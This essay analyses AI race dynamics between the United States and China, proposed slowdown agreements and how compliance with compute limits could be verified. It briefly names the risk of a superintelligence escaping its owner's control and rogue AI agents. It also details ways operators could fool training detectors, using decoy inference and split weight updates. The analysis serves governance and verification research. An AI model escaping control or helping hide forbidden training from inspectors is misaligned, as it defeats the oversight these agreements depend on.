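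Leaders also act on their own estimate of p₁, which may be wrong. If the true risk were 60% but a president thought it was 5%, the president would race. Two leaders can also read the same evidence differently, so that one faces a stag hunt and the other a prisoner's dilemma. A deal between them would be fragile, because the second would expect to gain by breaking it and the first would know this.

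### What makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early model of an AI race in which teams of developers trade safety for speed. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

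When nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, the risk of disaster for n teams with enmity e is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. With μ = 1 and maximum enmity, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk in the model. In reality some risk would remain, but the direction of the effect is plausible and suggests that better relations between two governments might reduce the danger even without a treaty.

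More surprisingly, letting two hostile teams in the model see each other's capabilities raises the risk from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a close rival drops precautions to stay ahead. This complicates any plan that starts with transparency, since inspectors might reveal that the race is close before anything restrains the competitors. Armstrong and colleagues note, however, that secrecy can hinder the trust that teams would need for an agreement. The teams in their model cannot make agreements and can only react to one another.

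### The case against racing, on its own terms

Katzke and Futerman start from the argument that the United States must build superintelligence before China does. This argument rests on two assumptions: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. They grant both assumptions but argue that these would make racing disastrous.

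A nuclear power that saw its rival about to neutralize its deterrent would have a reason to attack the rival's data centers first, perhaps with cyber or conventional weapons to try to keep the war small. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to escalate to war. An AI able to defeat a superpower's military could also defeat its owner if it escaped control, and a race leaves less time to prevent that. Even an AI that stayed under control would give the few people running it enormous power over everyone else in their country. Katzke and Futerman think this would probably undermine the democracy the project was supposed to defend. A state that took these risks seriously would prefer mutual restraint even to racing alone, which makes the situation a stag hunt.

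This is a strong reply to people who hold both assumptions and still want to race. It does little to persuade a leader who expects AI to spread gradually through the economy, as electricity did, because that leader has no sudden military advantage to fear. Katzke and Futerman also take no position on how likely a loss of control is, and one of their examples shows a rational state choosing to race. In it, the United States thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, but a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't, and it regards the two outcomes as equally bad. It therefore decides to build, and only confidence that China would also hold back could change that decision.

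Trump appears to accept that the AI race has a prize but not that it is dangerous. "You're probably not going to have a second place," he said on the day he signed the White House Accord, IANS reports. Someone who believes that the winner takes everything and that the risk is a hoax faces a prisoner's dilemma, however good the argument for a stag hunt. Taking the danger into account changes the payoffs. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND publication, finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

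Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, try to work out how bad a catastrophe would have to be. (Aguirre, the proponent of Tool AI, is a co-author.) Their two states either pause, which is safe, or race, which improves a state's odds of winning but carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. They measure the cost of catastrophe against the value of winning safely, which they set at 1. Their formulas give the following results for two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, when both are fairly sure what building superintelligence would take:

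- If the cost is below about 1.6, both states race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a stag hunt.
- Above about 8.9, each pauses even if the other races.

If the loser still kept 30% of the prize, the first threshold would fall to about 0.8. Many people would put the harm of human extinction far above all of these numbers. A leader who thinks the worst case is some expensive cyberattacks would put its harm below them.

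Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls, safety summits and new government safety institutes since 2023. These are decent evidence of growing concern, but a government gives up far less by setting up an institute than by surrendering a lead. They also acknowledge that their model treats each country as a single player making one decision.

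### Whether China would sign because it is behind

In the same model, a large lead can leave only the leader willing to pause. Suppose the leader would win nine times out of ten if both sides did the same thing. It would then pause once the cost of catastrophe reached about 1, even if its rival kept racing. The follower would join that pause only once the cost reached about 3.7. At any cost between the two, the leader pauses while the follower keeps racing. The follower gains little from a mutual pause because it would probably still lose, only more slowly.

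Plan A relies on the opposite claim, that the country behind has more reason to sign. According to Astral Codex Ten, the reasoning is that Chinese leaders would share American worries about speed, social disruption and extinction, but would also see that they were losing, so an enforced tie would be a gain for them. The two views differ because they involve different deals. Under Plan A, the models built under the shared ceiling would be available to everyone, so China would get a place at the frontier that it might never have won by racing. A deal that slowed both sides but kept America in front would give China much less, so China would have to believe in a much higher risk before signing. Amodei's pacing plan, which must not let China overtake, is closer to this second kind of deal.

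Estimates of how far China is behind depend on the measure. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient. The estimate compares two sites and doesn't show how much compute each country has in total, though a gap this large suggests that China is behind.

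The gap between models is smaller. According to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Chinese models are often cheaper than American ones and by some measures just as capable. This may be partly due to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a stronger one. In September, three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and said that many AI companies use the technique. A follower that can copy the leader has less to fear from being behind, at least until the leader stops releasing its best models. Compute would also matter more once AI systems did most of the research, because that research would run on chips. Plan A predicts that an advantage in compute will therefore widen the American lead.

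*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an online critique of Plan A, puts the American lead at perhaps eight months. The critic doubts that China would feel weak enough to sign. China is ahead in batteries, solar panels, industrial robots, electricity production and many other industries. The critic is also unsure whether the American lead will grow, whether eight months would be enough for dominance and, if it were, whether China would notice in time. To sign, China, a rising and confident power, would have to decide within a few years that only one of the most intrusive agreements in history could save it.

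A Plan A co-author conceded in the comments that the argument for China signing a deal would be much weaker if China caught up, or failed to realize that a gap of a few months could be fatal. But the United States would then have more reason to want a deal, the co-author said, because whoever is falling behind always does. The critic accepted this, but both sides have to sign, and whatever makes one keener is likely to make the other more reluctant. Plan A assumes the United States would sign. Alexander says the scenario makes the country "wise and foresightful by narrative fiat" and requires only its rivals to behave believably.

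AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that the United States and China have reasons to agree to limits regardless of who is ahead. Mass unemployment, terrorists armed by AI and rogue agents would cause turmoil in both countries, whichever had built the systems. Secrets also leak from AI companies so easily that a country racing at full speed would soon bring its rival up to the same level. The commentary recommends that the United States slow its own companies and offer China mutual inspections. Such an offer works best in a stag hunt, where neither side wants to break the deal once the other has slowed down. It therefore depends on political leaders coming to share this view of the risks, which may take a serious shock, according to the commentary.

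### Who would settle disputes

Even if both governments wanted a deal, they would need a way to handle disagreements under it. Plan A describes in great detail how each side would watch the other's chips and could disable them if the deal broke down. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan contains almost nothing about how the two governments would decide which uses of those chips to allow.

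The critic quotes an episode that Plan A sets in 2031. A Chinese company makes progress on continual learning, which would let an AI learn on the job after its release and would have huge economic value. But safety checks are done before release, so they would miss anything the AI learned afterwards. Chinese regulators think the technique is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The US president phones Xi Jinping, and after the two bargain, threaten and yell, Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. In general, a practice becomes illegal when most countries, weighted by bargaining power, think it is unsafe.

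The critic asks whether Plan A calls for "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". International agreements normally narrow what countries have to bargain over. The World Trade Organization, for example, has a dispute procedure meant to produce different results than a contest of strength would. The critic suspects that Plan A has no such procedure because none would suit both sides. Two members cannot outvote each other, and neither Washington nor Beijing would want to give other countries the deciding vote. The scenario also depends on its international body making good decisions, but there is little reason to expect the more powerful side in an argument to be the wiser one.

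The Plan A author answered that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. The AI Futures Project holds that even a loose arrangement, with open research and each side able to disable the other's chips, would be a big improvement on the present. The critic replied that the looseness would itself discourage signing, because a leader would be exchanging a vague danger from AI for the definite danger that a rival could cripple the country's economy at will, possibly in a dispute unrelated to AI.

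Both could be right, because a loose deal might be better than none even if no government would sign it. Agreeing in advance on a default would help. If a disputed technique stayed banned until both governments approved it, neither would have to threaten the other to keep it banned. But each could use its veto to hold back an industry in which the other was ahead. A halt would give governments less to argue about at first, since it begins with a ban. But they would eventually have to agree that it was safe to resume, and the country that expected to win the restarted race would probably be the first to think so.

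### What Washington and Beijing did in 2026

Neither the Chinese nor the US government showed interest in Amodei's September call for an AI slowdown. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that his essay called for cooperation with China, but also asked Washington to stop selling the country powerful chips and chipmaking equipment and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to data centers abroad. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry responded by warning against "fearmongering", and the state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, according to KPBS. Trump said that efforts to make his administration slow AI down were part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China get ahead.

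The two governments did hold their first AI dialogue that month, during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that when Xi visited Washington a few days later, he and Trump agreed to another round in November and to a channel for reporting AI-related incidents. They did not agree to slow AI development. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Xi said that AI must always remain under human control, which commits China to very little without a definition of control.

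The incident channel could still be useful. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, compared the need for it to the Cold War link between the Kremlin and the White House. He pointed out that most governments have no AI department, so it is unclear whom to call in an emergency (ABP Live, *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead*). A channel can change what each side believes about the other, which matters a great deal in a stag hunt, but it doesn't change what either would gain by racing.

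US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a somewhat wider agenda on November 10. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

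Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The agreement wouldn't limit how capable AI becomes. It would help a slowdown mainly by giving the two governments practice in making and keeping a smaller promise.

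Three days before that meeting, the US Commerce Department had issued new rules restricting remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries opposed them, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Such restrictions widen the compute gap, which strengthens Plan A's argument that China needs an enforced tie. But they also make a deal less likely by supporting Beijing's suspicion that American talk of safety is really about containment, which makes it harder to believe that Washington would ever grant a tie. The restrictions are easier to justify as part of pacing without China, which depends on keeping a lead. In treaty negotiations, they may be most useful as a concession, but Greer said in September that advanced chips were not part of the talks.

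### Declarations by other governments

Other governments were more willing to make public commitments. On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. It promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Without the two leading AI powers, the Call cannot slow frontier AI development, but others can hold the companies that signed to their public promises, whatever position their own governments take.

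On November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). A year is a short time for a treaty, but AI is advancing so quickly that a much longer deadline might be useless.

A week later, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In 2027, Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of major economies, which includes the United States and China. It plans to use the presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, the Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*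 (November 2026).

As announced, none of the three caps compute or capability. The Compact's advantage over the Paris Call is that Britain will put it to the G20, which includes both rivals. But the G20 works by consensus, so either rival could block the Compact or weaken it until it required nothing new. According to VOA, Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

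## Whether each side could check that the other complies

Even if two governments both wanted to slow AI down, each would need to know that the other was doing it. Research is hard to monitor because ideas spread in conversation and anyone with access to a finished model can copy it. Verification plans start with chips because they are physical objects that somebody has to manufacture, house, power and cool.

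Few companies can make an advanced AI chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Thousands of chips running together are also hard to hide. According to TechSpot, Epoch AI finds large data centers from permits and from satellite and aerial images of their cooling equipment, and estimates that Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio draws about 691 megawatts.

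A complete verification regime would have five steps:

1. Account for every new chip from the factory onward.
2. Locate the chips that already exist.
3. Move them to declared sites.
4. Inspect what they run there.
5. Investigate anything that looks wrong.

### Counting and locating the chips

New chips are the easier part to verify. Inspectors would follow each one from fabrication through packaging to installation, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop production. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work today, because a factory for frontier chips is too big and complex to build in secret. But this tracking would need China's cooperation as well as Taiwan's. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi in early 2025 that he was leading more than 2,000 companies toward at least 70% self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export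 Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. American sales records do not cover chips made in China, so American inspectors would need access to Chinese factories and their past records.

Existing chips are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings that house only 15%. They think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Plan A gives a higher estimate, that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Astral Codex Ten explains that most of them sit in giant data centers that are hard to hide, and that the customer records of companies like Nvidia and TSMC would lead to the rest. The missing 1.5% would come to about 300,000 chips worldwide. The higher estimate is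 plausible because governments, unlike Epoch AI, could force companies to disclose their records, but nobody has attempted such a count.

Whether inspectors could find a hidden site depends heavily on its size. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs a cooling plant that looks oddly large for its building. An automated classifier that Joshua Clymer built for satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts in its test and missed every smaller one. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-meter container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection gets much harder below 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that inspectors could not rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 if the owner was actively hiding them. The 10,000 figure comes from a single open study, and intelligence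 agencies may be able to do better.

The halt treaty would allow at most 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, but satellites can reliably find only sites at least 625 times larger. The limit is so low because larger clusters could finish a banned training run quickly. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, 16 of them would need about five years to complete a banned run of 10²⁴ FLOP, but 1,000 would need only a month. To find clusters too small for satellites to detect reliably, the parties would have to depend on sales records, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Aguirre's caps for Tool AI, as listed by Koopmanschap and Barten, are much looser, at 10²⁷ FLOP for a training run and 10²⁰ operations a second for a cluster, which would take around 100,000 H100s. Violations on that scale would be far easier to spot, but developers could legally train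 much more capable models.

Both the halt treaty and Plan A would then gather the chips into declared sites, where inspectors could install their own equipment and an operator could cut power to a whole building from one point. Scher and colleagues argue that remote checks cannot yet replace physical access, because an owner who kept chips at an unknown address could refuse to update the chips' software. Many existing buildings could probably serve as declared sites. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Kokotajlo, give an estimate that about 99% of AI-relevant compute is in large data centers that governments could declare.

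### Smuggled chips

American export controls already depend on knowing where chips go, and they have not kept Nvidia's chips out of China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that he believed smugglers were bringing computers containing Nvidia chips into China. He said this happened far down the supply chain, through "our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted chips or broken export law.

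Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a data center operator based in Singapore. Nvidia's general counsel put the company on a no-sell list in June 2025, after Megaspeed blocked some attempts to inspect shipments (Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*). Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating. The Justice Department is also investigating. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Huang had earlier claimed to have counted all of Megaspeed's chips, and that some were now reportedly turning up in Shanghai (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Representative Brian Mast, who questioned Huang and the general counsel in closed sessions that week, said Nvidia probably had the controls of a video game chip company (KIOS's *Nvidia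 CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026)).

Huang's admission exposes a weakness in the part of Plan A's search that relies on customer records, though it doesn't show how many chips have been smuggled. Records that are reliable for the first buyer may be worthless by the third. Smuggled chips are also ideal for a covert project, because the paperwork places them in another country. Export controls are an unusually hard test of tracking, though, since the country receiving the chips has no reason to help. Under a treaty, both governments would have to declare their chips and admit inspectors. That would expose ordinary smugglers, but a government that meant to cheat would still protect its own hidden stock.

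AI chips could be tracked better than they are now. Nvidia plans to deploy tracking software called Fleet Intelligence, and two bills with bipartisan support, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, would tighten controls on chip exports. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a way to check a chip's location from how quickly it answers trusted servers. No signal travels faster than light, so a fast enough answer proves that the chip is near the server. Export enforcers don't use this method yet. According to the paper, they could do so with existing technology, and this would be a useful trial for wider AI agreements.

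But location checks cannot show who is using a chip. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports of Chinese developers using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. To detect remote use, auditors would have to examine how much compute cloud companies provide to each customer. The paper also proposes this check and rates it as more invasive.

### Checking what the chips are doing

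At a declared site, inspectors first need to know whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one (inference). The simplest method is physical inspection, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes as deployable now, but it takes a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring. The survey also cites an earlier judgment that the most demanding audits, which include continuous monitoring for active deception, are not yet feasible.

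Sensors could fill some of the gaps. Training has a distinctive pattern because chips alternate between computing and exchanging results, then update the model's weights. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), software that read physical signals from the hardware recognized 94% to 100% of ordinary training. The software had learned from examples of every model in the test, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar one. The researchers also tried to fool it, for instance by breaking up the weight update or mixing real training with decoy inference.

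Power readings alone are easier to misinterpret. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested three detection rules on five non-training loads that resembled training, including regular bursts of ordinary inference. Every rule classified all five as training at least 97% of the time. Two of the rules also missed about half the cases of asynchronous training, in which the machines do not all update together. An operator could exploit both weaknesses by running harmless decoys until inspectors stopped taking alarms seriously. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) attempts the narrower task of checking whether the current a chip draws matches the work its owner has declared. Its measurements come from an Nvidia H200, while a frontier data center has many thousands of chips.

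Another approach is to record all the data that enters or leaves a data center. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a device that would sit on the cables and compute a hash of all the traffic. A hash is a short code that identifies data without revealing it. The inspecting country would receive only the hashes, while the operator kept the data. Inspectors could later pick hashes at random and demand that the operator feed the matching data into a secure facility, which would rerun the work and report whether it matched the operator's declaration.

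Random checks are efficient because a cheater has to survive all of them. If a fraction p of the records is false, k checks will catch at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With 3,200 checks, inspectors would have a 96% chance of catching an operator who had falsified 0.1% of its records. If only one record in a million were false, the chance would be about 0.3%. The method is therefore much better at exposing sustained cheating than a single brief violation. It is meant to keep the results of forbidden work from leaving the building, but it doesn't directly stop the work itself. It also can't do anything about sites that inspectors don't know about.

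Nobody has built the device. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration version. They say full deployment raises harder questions, such as whether the optical signals would need amplifying after the device split them and whether manufacturers could produce enough of the equipment in time.

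### Three designs

The halt treaty, Plan A and a third proposal, Whole-Lab Inspection, combine these methods in different ways.

| | Halt treaty | Plan A | Whole-Lab Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main limits | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and research that advances general AI | A shared ceiling on capability | Automated AI research and gains from later stages of training, for example |
| How inspectors find chips | Intelligence, mandatory reports, surprise inspections | Visibility of giant data centers, customer records, factory audits | Production and sales records, satellite images, electricity use |
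| How they check use | Physical access to chips, interviews with researchers | Monitoring devices in audited sites | Access to staff, offices, logs and messages |
| New technology needed | Little at first | Yes, one to two years away | None |

Under the halt treaty, inspectors would check that permitted medium-sized training runs used only approved methods. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the treaty also caps post-training, the refinement of a model after its initial training, at 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research the treaty bans, so interviews and whistleblower programs could cover a large share of them.

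When inspectors cannot tell what a group of chips is doing, the treaty lets them have the chips switched off and verify that they stay off. The treaty therefore depends less on new technology than its strictness suggests, because checking that a machine is off is much easier than checking that it is obeying a complicated rule. But the treaty is also supposed to keep existing AI services running, and some of them would be shut down whenever inspectors could not resolve their doubts.

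Plan A can't rely as easily on switching chips off, because its economic boom and its safety research both need enormous numbers of chips in use. It relies on monitoring devices, which Astral Codex Ten estimates would take a year or two to get ready. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo's team estimates the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, adding perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data center. For the Prometheus data center, which TechSpot reports has cost $18 billion to build so far, that would be $18 million to $180 million.

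*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft describing a similar system, sets a target of less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. Cost estimates for equipment that nobody has built are often too low, but Plan A's estimate could be ten times too low and the true cost would still be no more than 10% of the hardware's. Cost is therefore less likely to delay Plan A than engineering or politics.

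In an August 2026 article in AI Frontiers, Choussat and Khoja argued that governments need not wait for any of this equipment and proposed Whole-Lab Inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's AI companies, with read-only access to messages, code, work logs and records of compute use. They would resemble the embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan, except that some would answer to a rival government. Choussat and Khoja say most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes, so much of the monitoring would consist of sharing existing data. Inspectors could audit the jobs that used the most compute, question the staff who ran them and use AI to search the logs.

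This design is the quickest to start, and it can enforce rules that chip sensors can't, such as a limit on how long AI agents may work without supervision. But it also reveals each country's trade secrets to its rival. Choussat and Khoja reply that rival states can already steal them. That may be true today, but a company that expects to fix its security will not want to make the loss permanent. A government that controlled a company could also order it to falsify its logs, so inspectors would still need to check the logs against the hardware.

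They also cite the American and Russian inspectors who counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. This is a good precedent for counting chips but a weaker one for judging research, because inspectors can count warheads without understanding how they work.

### Interpreting the evidence

All three designs produce evidence that people must interpret. A mismatched hash could mean secret training, faulty software or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. According to the working draft, a full system would screen millions of workloads a day, so even one false alarm per million would mean several every day. A cheater could dismiss each real alarm as a malfunction. Officials who treated every malfunction as cheating would soon destroy the agreement, and the draft cites the overconfident intelligence about Iraq's weapons as a warning. Officials may also prefer one interpretation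 because they want to protect a trade deal or already distrust a rival.

The critic who called the AI Futures Project's plan a recurring Cuban Missile Crisis contrasts it with nuclear deterrence, where radar can show both sides that missiles are in the air. In the critic's view, a warning about dangerous AI would be more like an announcement that someone might have launched, made by a panel of experts known for disagreeing.

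The draft's answer is to settle as much as possible beforehand. Engineers would test the system to learn what its false alarms look like, and the parties would agree on steps of increasing disclosure that ended with a finding of either error or malice. Inspectors also don't need to catch everything. Cheating doesn't pay if

chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain

If the penalty for being caught is ten times the gain from cheating, any chance of detection above 10% is enough to deter it. This works well when the advantage from cheating is small, but badly if a government believes that cheating would bring lasting military dominance, because no penalty may be large enough to outweigh that.

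An agreed procedure would help with honest mistakes, which probably cause the most alarms. It can't force a government to accept an unwelcome finding, and the draft doesn't specify what procedure would satisfy both sides. Plan A doesn't describe a formal way to settle disputes either. A halt would leave somewhat less to interpret, because a banned training run is easier to define than a dangerous research result.

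### Whether inspection would become surveillance

Equipment that monitors what a data center is doing may also reveal what its customers are doing. The critic of Plan A argues that the plan's optical taps would give governments physical access to readable AI traffic. If people came to use AI for business, politics and private advice, as Plan A predicts, that access would cover nearly everything they did.

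Plan A does provide for "zero data retention", under which an AI company does not store what its users write. But the critic says that it caps how much computing worldwide may run on those terms:

- 100,000 H100-equivalents for consumer use with zero data retention
- 100 million with a probabilistic version of it
- 100 billion with no such protection

If all three reached their caps, the fully private tier would have about a millionth of the total, so only relatively weak models could run in it. Plan A would also ban new advanced open-weight models, which anyone can download, so that people couldn't get around the caps by running a strong model on their own machines. The critic adds that the plan includes extensive measures to stop either country from abandoning the compute deal but nothing comparable to make them respect privacy, so a government could drop the privacy rules and keep the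 rest.

Kokotajlo answered that surveillance would be worse under most of the alternatives, which would leave frontier AI to fewer companies in fewer countries and tell the public less about how it was trained. He said Plan A would still work acceptably without the open-weight ban and with a much larger share of computing under zero data retention. He granted that governments could start with Plan A and slide into a more authoritarian version, but thought the same was true of the other plans. In his interview with Rodriguez, he said that research should be almost totally transparent but customers' conversations should stay private.

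The critic's figures therefore describe one version of the plan, which its lead author is willing to change. His answer doesn't remove the worry that governments would discard any privacy rules they had agreed to. Another commenter noted that the US government can in theory already read conversations with AI models on large companies' servers. But it normally has to demand them from a company, and a different commenter called direct access to the hardware a substantial escalation. The critic also compared open-weight models to strong encryption, which protects even people who don't use it. When many ordinary people use a private option, using it doesn't look suspicious, and everyone else can switch to it if they need to.

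Designs that reveal only hashes would protect privacy better, but mainly from foreign inspectors. The working draft assumes that a government and its companies act together, and it tries to keep their secrets from the inspecting country. It does not protect users from their own government. Checking old hashes also requires somebody to keep the original data or be able to reproduce it exactly, which is hard to reconcile with a promise to store nothing. Planners could exempt some private use from these checks, as Plan A appears to do, but a cheater could then hide violations in the exempt use. A small cap on exempt use limits how much could be hidden, but allowing more private use would weaken that safeguard.

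The halt treaty would subject researchers to closer monitoring than ordinary users. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the treaty's powers to track researchers and monitor training, and they suggest narrow legal authority, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards. They think the danger is greater without a treaty, because superintelligence might give one to ten people unrivaled power. But the treaty would become more intrusive if algorithms kept improving. If they became three times more efficient each year, work that needs 16 H100s today would need only one in about two and a half years, and eventually an ordinary home computer would be enough. Scher and colleagues say that monitoring home computers would be morally undesirable even if it were possible, and they want to restrict AI research partly so that this never becomes necessary.

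## Whether limits would last long enough

An agreement that works at first can still fail later. AI may become so cheap to build that limits on compute hardly matter, a covert project may overtake the legal ones, or a government may withdraw. The pathways also require limits to last for very different periods, from a year or two for pacing to perhaps decades for a halt.

### Cheaper methods

Effective compute combines the size of a training run with the quality of the methods behind it:

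effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

A cap on training runs restricts physical compute but not improvements in algorithms. If a new method gets the same result from a third of the operations, effective compute triples without any new chips. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) splits the recent growth of effective compute into three yearly factors: about 1.5 from better chips, 2.5 from higher spending on chips and 3 from better algorithms, which multiply to about 11. If an agreement stopped all growth in physical compute, better algorithms would still triple effective compute every year.

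The factor of 3, which Scher and colleagues also use, is quite uncertain. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months. It therefore fell by a factor of 2.7 a year (95% confidence interval about 1.8 to 6.3).

The newest estimate, from Anson Ho in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), is much higher. Ho put the gain at around 10 times a year, counting post-training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", partly because companies often don't reveal how much compute they used. The gain may be faster still for a covert project that only has to match what somebody else has already achieved. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI,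 where Scher and colleagues work, finds that the least compute needed to match a given level of capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year.

The table shows what different rates would mean for a fixed cap and for a covert project with 0.5% of the world's AI compute.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Growth in effective compute under a fixed cap after five years | Years until the covert project can match today's largest training run |
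|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2.5 times | 29 |
| 1.5 times | 7.6 times | 13 |
| 3 times | 243 times | 4.8 |
| 10 times | 100,000 times | 2.3 |

The last column is ln(200) ÷ ln(yearly gain), because 0.5% is one part in 200. The figures overstate how long the agreement would hold back a covert project, because they are calculated as if today's largest run had used every AI chip in the world. If the run used only a tenth of them, a covert project with a yearly gain of 3 would match it in 2.7 years instead of 4.8.

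Regulators could keep lowering the cap, but *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that dangerous training would eventually fit on small clusters that nobody monitors. The halt treaty would face this problem fairly soon if research continued. If the compute needed fell by a factor of 3 each year, a run that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need only 10²² after about four years, and the treaty requires no approval or monitoring below that level.

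Slowing algorithmic research would make limits last much longer. If an agreement cut the yearly algorithmic gain from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.5, a fixed cap would allow about 8 times as much effective compute after five years instead of 243 times, and the covert project would need 13 years instead of about 5. The halt treaty is meant to slow this research by banning it. Under Plan A, governments would decide which new methods companies may use, and most progress would come from larger training runs.

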